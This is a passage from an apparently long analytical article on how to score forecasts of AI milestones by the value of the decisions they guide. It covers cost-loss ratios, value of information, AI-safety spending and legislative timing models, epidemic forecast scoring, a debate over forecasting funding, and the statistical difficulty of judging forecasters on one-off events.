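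Now suppose the forecaster said 90%, the company ordered 30 units, and the milestone arrived on time. Customers were slow to adopt the new systems, though, and demand only tripled. The company's regret is $27 billion, but the forecaster did nothing to deserve that. A fairer score uses the average cost of each order, given what happened with the milestone:

| Order | Average cost if the milestone arrives | Average cost if it doesn't |
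|---|---|---|
| 3 | $18.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 10 | $12.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 30 | $8.7 billion | $23.2 billion |

Since the milestone arrived, the best order was 30 units, and the 90% forecast has zero regret. A 50% forecast would have led the company to order 10 units, for a regret of $4.0 billion. If the milestone hadn't arrived, the regret would have been $19.4 billion for the 90% forecast and $1.4 billion for the 50% forecast. The $27 billion was due to slow adoption, and the company would have to ask whether its own adoption forecast was poor or just unlucky.

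## How would a forecast be scored against a policy or funding decision?

A company that orders too much computing capacity can find most of the loss in its accounts. But a charity that funds AI safety research, or a legislature that regulates AI, is mostly trying to make a disaster less likely, and nobody can observe afterwards how much the risk fell. So whoever scores the forecast has to rely on a model of what each choice would have achieved. The charity can use the same model beforehand to work out whether a forecast is worth paying for.

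### Value before and after the fact

The value of information is the gain a decision-maker expects from learning something before choosing. For a study that could produce several results:

Value of information = average of the best expected payoff after each possible result − best expected payoff without the study

The average weights each result by its probability.

The warehouse company can pay $1 million to prepare its building for robots or risk a $10 million conversion. Suppose it gives the robots an 8% chance. That is below its cost–loss ratio of 0.1, so it does nothing and expects to lose $0.8 million. A forecasting team now offers it a study, which has a 25% chance of raising the company's probability to 26% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 2%. (The two results have to average 8%. If the company expected the study to raise its estimate, it should have raised it already.)

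If the study's result is 26%, the company would pay the $1 million. If the result is 2%, it would do nothing and expect to lose $0.2 million. Its average cost with the study is therefore 0.25 × $1 million + 0.75 × $0.2 million = $0.4 million. Its expected cost without the study is $0.8 million, so the study is worth up to $0.4 million.

The forecast value, which the scorer works out once the outcome is known, can be very different:

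| Study's result | Do the robots arrive? | Chance of this happening | Forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | Yes | 6.5% | +$9 million |
| 26% | No | 18.5% | −$1 million |
| 2% | Yes | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2% | No | 73.5% | 0 |

The forecast is worth $0.4 million on average, the same as the value of information. But the study has a 75% chance of changing nothing and an 18.5% chance of losing the company money, so even a study well worth buying will usually look like a waste afterwards.

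The value of information is never negative for someone who makes good choices given their beliefs, because they can ignore what they learn. Calculating it also means taking the study's reliability on trust, so a forecaster who promises a decisive answer will seem more valuable than one who admits to doubts. A funder can use it to help decide whether to commission a forecast, but not to judge whether the forecast was good.

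### When should a funder spend its money?

A funder of AI safety work should spend quickly if they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years. If they expect it in decades, they can invest the money and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice for a single imaginary funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, meaning the ability to get safety ideas put into practice. The rest stays invested. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

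Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, then used the model to value a change of mind about timelines. The short timeline had a median of 2027, with a 50% chance of arrival between 2025 and 2030. The medium timeline had a median of 2039 and a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060. The gain from changing one's mind is:

*U*(new plan, given the new belief) − *U*(old plan, given the new belief)

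Each plan is the best one for the belief it is based on. *U* is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted so that later successes count for less. A second version of the model replaces money with the capacity of the people working on AI risk. Each year they can build capacity, for example by training and hiring, or use it up on work that reduces the risk directly.

The results in *How important are accurate AI timelines* for a funder who was certain of the wrong timeline are:

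| Version | Funder was sure of | Correct timeline | *U* with old plan | *U* with new plan | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Medium | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Short | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Medium | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Short | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

In both versions, correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines produces the larger gain. Someone who wrongly expects AGI soon spends resources that would have grown. The post's summary reports the larger gain for the opposite correction, but its detailed results and discussion agree with the table. The table assumes a 10% chance that AGI would go well if it arrived immediately. Cook found the largest gains when success was harder than that and the smallest when it was easier, probably because the funder does well with almost any plan when the problem is easy.

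These gains are for people who were certain of the wrong timeline. Most funders are less sure, so they have less to gain. Suppose a funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely and can follow only the plans in the first two rows. The slower plan is slightly better, with an expected *U* of (0.178 + 0.172) ÷ 2 = 0.175. If the funder could learn the correct timeline before choosing, the expected *U* would be (0.213 + 0.172) ÷ 2 = 0.1925. The information is therefore worth 0.0175, a gain of 10%. The gain would be smaller if the funder could also choose an intermediate plan.

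Cook found little or no gain when the funder's probability for short timelines moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moved from 40% to 60%. If the funder can choose only between spending fast and spending slowly, a small move can make it switch plans, but the gain is still small. This funder loses 0.045 if it spends fast by mistake and 0.035 if it spends slowly by mistake, so it should spend fast only if it gives short timelines a probability above 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.035), or about 56%. A move from 53% to 59% would make it switch, but the expected gain would be only about 0.002, because the two plans are almost equally good near the threshold.

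A forecast can also do harm. If it persuades the funder to switch from the medium timeline to the short one, and the medium one was correct, *U* falls by 26%, from 0.172 to 0.127.

All these figures depend on Cook's guesses about how hard the problem is, how quickly extra spending loses its effect and how heavily to discount the future. Cook expected a more robust version of the model to show the same pattern with smaller gains. The short timeline's median was more than four years away in December 2022 and is now next year. A funder who became convinced of short timelines today would therefore have far less time to spend differently, so the 20% gain no longer applies.

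Some choices hardly depended on the forecast even then. Cook thought the community was spending too slowly even for medium timelines, so spending an extra dollar was a good idea on either timeline.

The funder's forecast would be hard to score afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2030, both timelines will fit, because 2030 is at the late end of the short timeline's middle range and the early end of the medium timeline's. The outcome also will not show whether the funder's plan raised the chance of success by three or four percentage points. The scorer could put the actual arrival date into the model and compare what the two plans would have achieved, but the score's accuracy would then depend on the model's.

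### A rule that takes 18 months to start

Legislators face a lead time too. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced plans for the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most measures in the discussion draft would take effect after 18 months. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders.

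If such a law passed in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Only measures that took effect immediately could help with a milestone that arrived before then. Whether those measures are worth adopting depends on the probability that the milestone arrives within those 18 months, not on whether the forecaster's median is 2031 or 2045.

Suppose a legislature is considering safeguards that would last 18 months. They cost 1 unit, and they prevent a loss of 10 units if the milestone arrives in that period, so the cost–loss ratio is 0.1. One forecaster puts the probability of arrival in that period at 0.08, and another puts it at 0.25.

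| | Milestone arrives within 18 months | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the 0.08 forecast (no safeguards) | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of following the 0.25 forecast (safeguards) | 1 | 1 |

With the 0.08 forecast as the reference, the 0.25 forecast has a value of +9 if the milestone arrives and −1 if it doesn't, so it is better to follow whenever the true probability is above 0.1. But it has the better expected Brier score only when the true probability is above 0.165, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true probability is 0.12, the 0.08 forecast has the better expected Brier score, but following it loses 1.2 units on average, compared with 1 unit for following the 0.25 forecast.

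The legislature may also be able to wait. Suppose it can decide on the safeguards in six months, when it will have seen whether there are warning signs, such as a sudden jump in what new models can do. The safeguards will still cost 1 unit. The two forecasters expect:

| | 0.08 forecast | 0.25 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives in the first six months | 1% | 3% |
| Warning signs appear, and it arrives in the next twelve | 6% | 20% |
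| Warning signs appear, but it doesn't arrive in time | 6% | 20% |
| No warning signs, but it arrives in the next twelve | 1% | 2% |
| No warning signs and no arrival | 86% | 55% |
| **Expected cost of safeguards now** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Expected cost of never having them** | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| **Expected cost of waiting for warning signs** | 0.32 | 0.90 |

For the 0.25 forecast, waiting costs 0.03 × 10 for an early arrival, 0.4 × 1 for safeguards after warning signs and 0.02 × 10 for an arrival without warning signs, which totals 0.9. Waiting is now the best choice on both forecasts, although 0.25 is well above the cost–loss ratio. The two forecasts therefore have the same value for today's decision and may differ in value only when the legislature decides again.

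The result is sensitive to the chance of an early arrival. If the second forecaster moved two percentage points of the 20% into the first six months, waiting would cost 1.1 and the legislature should act at once. Someone scoring a forecast for this decision needs to know its probability of arrival within the first six months as well as within the full 18.

Passing the main rules six months later would move their start from July 2028 to January 2029, which would make a difference only if the milestone arrived between those dates.

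Waiting is also worth less if the legislature might not get another chance to act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote in October that the window for AI policy felt wide open, and feared that a weak law could close it.

### Scoring epidemic forecasts

Public health researchers have already scored real forecasts by how well they would guide hypothetical policy decisions. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) imagined an official who must divide a fixed stock of medical supplies among regions before knowing where patients will need them. The official uses a forecast to try to minimize the total shortage, and the best way to do this is to give every region the same chance of having enough.

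The allocation score is the shortage that results minus the shortage that perfect foresight would have left. Suppose there are 10 units for two regions, and the forecast gives their needs exponential distributions with averages of 1 and 4. The best split is 2 and 8. If the regions turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is 2 units short. Perfect foresight would still have left a shortage of 1, so the score is 1. A forecast with both averages doubled would produce the same split and score. As with a battery, an error in the overall level doesn't affect the score, because only the comparison between regions affects the choice.

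Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US hospital admissions during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in the winter of 2021–22. Each forecast looked 14 days ahead, and the official had 15,000 units to divide among the 50 states and Washington, DC. They compared the results with the weighted interval score, a close relative of the CRPS. These are some of the averages over 13 weeks, with lower numbers better in both columns:

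| Forecast or rule | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble, which combines many forecasts | 389 | 70 |
| Divide supplies by population | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline, which carries the latest figures forward | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

Most forecasts did well on both scores or badly on both. The same four of the nine models came top on each, though in a different order. But only the COVIDhub-ensemble did better than dividing supplies by population. The weighted interval score can't show this, because that rule of thumb involves no forecast to score.

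The scores' rankings differed more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, USC-SI_kJalpha had the best weighted interval score but left an avoidable shortage of 995. CU-select left only 669 because it more accurately predicted which states would need the most, even though its forecasts were generally too low.

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, studied a choice closer to the legislature's, in which a health service decides at the start of each flu season whether to pay for extra vaccination in case the season is severe. The Value Score is the share of the possible gain that a forecast achieves over relying on past experience. In the past, 32% of seasons had been severe, so a health service relying on that figure would pay for extra vaccination every year if its cost–loss ratio was below 0.32 and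 never if it was above.

One model, CU-BMA, gave the only severe season in the test a probability of 54.5%. It gave the six normal seasons between 1.8% and 38.5%. The probabilities that Gerlee and colleagues list lead to these total costs over the seven seasons, as multiples of the loss from one unprepared severe season:

| Cost–loss ratio | Cost using past experience | Cost using CU-BMA | Cost with perfect foresight | Value Score |
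|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

CU-BMA had the highest average Value Score of the seven individual models, at 0.47, but ranked second to last on a version of the logarithmic score. The model that ranked first on that version had an average Value Score of −0.10.

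That reversal is weak evidence about the models because it depends so much on one severe season. If CU-BMA had given that season a probability of 30% instead of 54.5%, it would have had no value at a ratio of 0.5. Averaging the Value Score across ratios also lets a missed season at one ratio outweigh good results at many others. At a ratio of 0.05, a model that never prompts the health service to prepare scores (0.35 − 1) ÷ (0.35 − 0.05) = −2.2, while the best possible score is 1. The Brier score avoids this problem because it adds up the regrets without dividing them by the possible gain.

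Neither study used costs from a real decision. Gerding and colleagues also left out supplies such as vaccines, which change how many people fall ill, because their method assumes that the official's choice doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption may also fail for warnings about AI.

### Who decides what a loss is worth?

The hardest part of scoring a policy forecast is agreeing on the losses. A battery owner can calculate the payoff from a price list, but the flu researchers had no such list. Gerlee and colleagues think a health service could estimate a range for its ratio of costs to losses from the costs of vaccination, hospital care, lost work and lasting illness. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* (2021) used a range of hypothetical ratios because its researchers didn't know the real costs and losses. Gerlee and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts by harm when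 people can estimate the costs and losses reliably or broadly agree on them.

AI regulation doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a regulator puts the cost–loss ratio of the temporary safeguards at 0.1. An AI company, which would bear the cost of delayed products, puts it at 0.3, and a safety campaigner who fears a far larger disaster puts it at 0.02. The company would reject the safeguards whether the forecast was 0.08 or 0.25, and the campaigner would support them either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one forecast over the other. The regulator would adopt the safeguards at 0.25 but not at 0.08, so only its choice depends on which forecast is right.

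Over several decisions, the parties can rank the forecasters in opposite orders. In the earlier example with four milestones, a regulator with a ratio of 0.1 would hire forecaster B, and a company with a ratio of 0.4 would hire forecaster A. Whoever sets the official ratio therefore determines which forecaster ranks higher, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

Some people would dispute whether delay prevents losses or causes them. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" for the benefits. On that view, delay can lead to more deaths than it prevents. If a rule does more harm than it prevents, no forecast can justify it, so every forecast has the same value. Meanwhile, Hashim and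 colleagues cite a poll which found that voters want the next US president to back an AI slowdown.

A law can imply a cost–loss ratio without stating one. Hashim says a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Raising the threshold for intervention has much the same effect as raising the cost–loss ratio, since the government then acts only when it is more confident of harm.

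False alarms may also do harm by reducing trust. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on assumptions about how losses build up. A legislature that passes expensive safeguards for a milestone that doesn't arrive may find it harder to pass them next time. A company and a campaigner would also disagree about how much harder.

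Publishing a Murphy diagram would let each party see the regret at its own ratio. The diagram would not determine which ratio the government should use, and it covers only losses that someone can quantify. Gerding and colleagues note that their score does not account for fairness between regions, and that an official using a forecast to keep the public informed may be unable to express the result as a loss.

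### Do forecasts change decisions at all?

All of these methods assume that someone acts on the forecast. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, disputes this. The essay estimates that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, has put close to $100 million into forecasting grants and investments. It argues that nobody can point to decisions this money clearly improved, whereas work on other causes has gotten hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 people from dying of malaria. The critic also suspects that people who enjoy forecasting mistake a game for useful work, as when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

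Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the effect is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to require as their models improve, and had advised senior US national security officials. His public example was the institute's tournament on existential risk, in which forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. He said this helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to offer grants for better tests. He added that forecasts of AI timelines already affect many people's choice of career.

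Rosenberg conceded that he had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and expert forecasters predicted AI progress, which they often underestimated, and that he was unsure whether the research would have enough impact in future. He thought the research should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

His examples are evidence that people use forecasts, which is necessary for the forecasts to have value but doesn't show that they do. To value the tournament's effect on the grants, a scorer would need to know whether Coefficient Giving would have offered the grants anyway, and whether the money did more good than it would have done elsewhere. The confidential cases may be stronger, but outsiders can't check them. The critic thought that helping AI companies make decisions was probably harmful.

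The critic's demand for visible results is also flawed, because a study with a positive value of information can easily change nothing, as the warehouse company's would three times out of four. A few large successes could pay for many such studies. Rosenberg noted that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. If forecasts made $10 billion of that spending 1% more effective, the gain would cover the whole $100 million, though nobody has shown that forecasts have this effect.

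Other replies took positions in between. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. This fits Cook's finding that small changes in probability are worth little. The staff member also thought the main benefit might come from producing the forecast, because it makes people ask precise questions and state their disagreements openly. If so, scoring only the final probability would leave out most of the benefit to the institution.

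The head of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, but said his organisation was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner complains that even organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own decisions and grantmaking.

Coefficient Giving has since closed its separate forecasting fund, which made $15.9 million of grants in 2025, though it may still pay for forecasting through its other funds. Another researcher who replied to the essay is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. If only some officials, chosen at random, received a forecast, the rest would show what people do without one. Rosenberg's examples lack that comparison, but even with it, the researcher would still have to decide which group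 had chosen better.

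## What can be scored when a milestone happens only once?

A randomised trial can repeat a decision across many officials, and the battery studies had more than 1,800 trading days in five years. But a milestone such as AGI or full automation will arrive on one date or never, so scorers will have at most one date against which to compare everyone's forecasts.

### How many outcomes would be enough?

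Suppose an event really has a 50% chance. One forecaster says 0.5 and another says 0.7. If the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If it doesn't, the second forecaster's score is worse by 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. On average the first forecaster does better by 0.04, but the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.2, five times as large.

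After one event, either forecaster is equally likely to be ahead. After ten independent events of the same kind, the worse forecaster still has a 17% chance of being ahead and a 21% chance of being level. Suppose a scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equally good forecasters. The number of independent events needed is:

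((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.04)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer depends heavily on how far apart the two forecasts are:

| First forecaster (correct) | Second forecaster | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 784 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 49 |

A scorer could therefore use five years of daily outcomes to distinguish 0.5 from 0.57, if the days were independent. The scorer would need about 56 events like an intelligence explosion to distinguish Erdil's 20% forecast from a 50% forecast if the true chance is 20%, and about 87 if it is 50%.

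Scoring by decisions has the same problem. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.6 protects on the 0.7 forecast but not on the 0.5 forecast. Following the 0.7 forecast saves 0.4 if the event happens and wastes 0.6 if it doesn't, so when the true probability is 0.5 it is worse by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation is again five times the average, and the scorer again needs 196 events. For a user with a ratio of 0.55, the number rises to 784, because the ratio is so close to the true probability that choosing wrongly loses little. A user with a ratio of 0.3 protects on either forecast, so no number of events would separate the two. Battery profit can also fail to separate good forecasts from bad ones, but it can be measured again every day.

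Even a whole tournament may not be enough to separate skill from chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In an older analysis of its own record, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It then simulated the same questions assuming its crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than 0.207.

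### Why twenty milestones may count as two

AI milestones tend to arrive early together or late together, because they share causes such as computing power, investment and better training methods. If a forecaster is wrong about one of those causes, many separate forecasts fail at once.

Let *r* be the correlation between two forecasters' score differences on any two milestones. Then *n* milestones are worth only this many independent ones:

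*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 20 milestones are equivalent to 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent events. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 6.9. Each added milestone helps less, since the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. Matching 196 independent events would require a correlation below about 0.005, however many milestones the scorer collected.

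Nobody has measured *r* for AI timelines, but it is unlikely to be that small. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on mathematics and computer-use tests are quite correlated with scores on coding tests, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, traces many of his own misses to one uncertainty in early 2025, whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast trend continued. A scorer who counted those misses separately would count one mistake several times.

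### Forecasts whose date has not come

A forecast that gives a distribution over dates includes probabilities for dates that have already passed, and those can be scored now. In the earlier example of a milestone that arrived during 2029, the slow forecast had the better score at the start of that year, 0.0125 against 0.34 (lower is better). A year later the fast forecast was ahead, with 0.38 against 0.50. The early score was proper, but it covered only deadlines that passed before the milestone arrived, which favor a slow forecast.

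The scorer has to use a calendar date as the cut-off and apply it to every milestone, including those still pending. Otherwise the early results will nearly all be "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and five do, three of them before 2028. At the start of 2028, three questions have resolved "yes" and none can yet have resolved "no". On those three, a rival who said 90% for everything has a Brier score of 0.01, against 0.25 for the first forecaster. At the end of 2030, the rival's score over all ten is 0.41 and the first forecaster's is still 0.25.

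This affects some of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Todd published his check in October 2026 and included forecasts for the end of that year. A record test score can only rise, so a forecast of it can prove too low before its date but can't prove too high until then.

Another approach is to measure how fast events are moving along a forecast path. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its early numerical predictions with what happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75% on preliminary data. At 65%, the events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimated pace depends on how they average the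 predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58–66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The new dates also assume that the pace will hold, so they are a new forecast rather than a score of the original.

People may never agree that some milestones have been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and a median year of 2050 if it happens. That is roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so a scorer who treated 2050 as an unconditional median would make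 the experts' forecast look earlier than it is.

If a panel decides whether AGI has arrived, the question will have a clear answer, but that answer will be the panel's opinion. If the panel were slow to recognise AGI, forecasters who expected slow recognition would score better. The framing also causes confusion. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanked the institute for correcting an error about a question of this kind in both its report and the announcement.

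### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues' extremist beat an ideal forecaster on extreme outcomes because of a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. The public usually asks about forecasts after a disaster, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look good whenever anyone checks. Lerch and colleagues cite the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian seismologists who went on trial for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, and they were cleared in 2015.

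Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50 milestones a 20% chance each, and ten arrive. Someone who looks only at those ten will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI, and someone who looks only at the other forty will conclude that the forecaster was an alarmist. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely grouping cases by outcome creates this bias. Grouping them by forecast avoids it. In this example, all 50 milestones had forecasts of 20%, and 20% of them arrived.

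Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but to show that he is a good forecaster, a scorer would have to collect all his forecasts, including any dramatic ones that failed.

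The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ideal forecaster beat the extremist even on extreme outcomes if the available information was good enough. For AI milestones several years away, it probably isn't, given how widely informed people disagree about them.

### The record so far

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. On AI, both groups expected too little:

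| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised as badly as the superforecasters were on QuALITY about one time in five. The probability of four independent surprises of that size is about 1 in 600, but if all four results depended on the same trend, it could be as high as 1 in 5. The table is good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but it is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

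The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their error on AI therefore wasn't part of a general habit of expecting slow progress.

Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured the algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. This matters for forecast value because a trend line is one of the obvious reference forecasts for AI.

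Forecasts made for 2025 were better. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by the early 2030s or sooner. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
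| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too high for some benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and too low for others, but revenue was almost double the forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

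The LEAP panel, which started in 2025, has mostly predicted slower AI progress than has occurred. In spring 2026, experts expected AI to do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. According to Todd, superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

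The largest surprise came in September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that carry a $1 million prize. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 had a median of about 2054 for a result of this kind, Todd reports. The forecasts with deadlines get very different Brier scores:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
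|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Todd, by the end of 2027 | 7% | 0.86 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026, by the end of 2026 | 5% | 0.90 |

The first figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose question also counted substantial help from AI. The last comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The experts score better than a coin toss, although AI reached the milestone fourteen years before their deadline. Todd scores far worse, despite expecting faster progress than most of the panel on other questions. The difference comes mainly from the deadlines, so the scores provide little evidence of who understood AI best.

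A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right", whereas some other groups' forecasts have been too slow.

ForecastBench, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems as forecasters on questions about topics such as share prices, interest rates and conflicts. It therefore says little directly about AI timelines, but it shows how much a large supply of questions helps. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the scale it now uses:

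Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. In spring 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and an adjustment for question difficulty.

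Kučinskas and colleagues describe the index as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does. A reader rightly questioned this. On a single question, the index equals 100% minus the absolute error, so someone who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. It therefore matters little on ForecastBench, but it would matter for a milestone that happens only once.

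None of these projects scored the value of forecasts, because they compared forecasts with outcomes without attaching a decision or a payoff. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that the benchmark falls short of what decision-makers need, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. It points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range, and that some AI systems copy market forecasts included in their instructions. A perfect copy would get a respectable Brier score but have no value to anyone who could already see the market.

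The tournament figures allow a rough estimate of value. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% was closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but only users with cost–loss ratios between 0.023 and 0.086 would have done better by following the experts. Users with higher ratios would have been unprotected whichever forecast they followed.

### Scoring more milestones, sooner

The most direct way to get more outcomes to score is to ask about many milestones in the next year or two. Each question could be tied to a decision, such as whether to renew a contract or tighten a security rule, so the scorer could measure the forecasts' value to the decision-maker as well as their quality. A forecaster who did badly on dozens of these questions would be hard to trust on a distant milestone.

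Forecasters who do well on near-term questions may not do well on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

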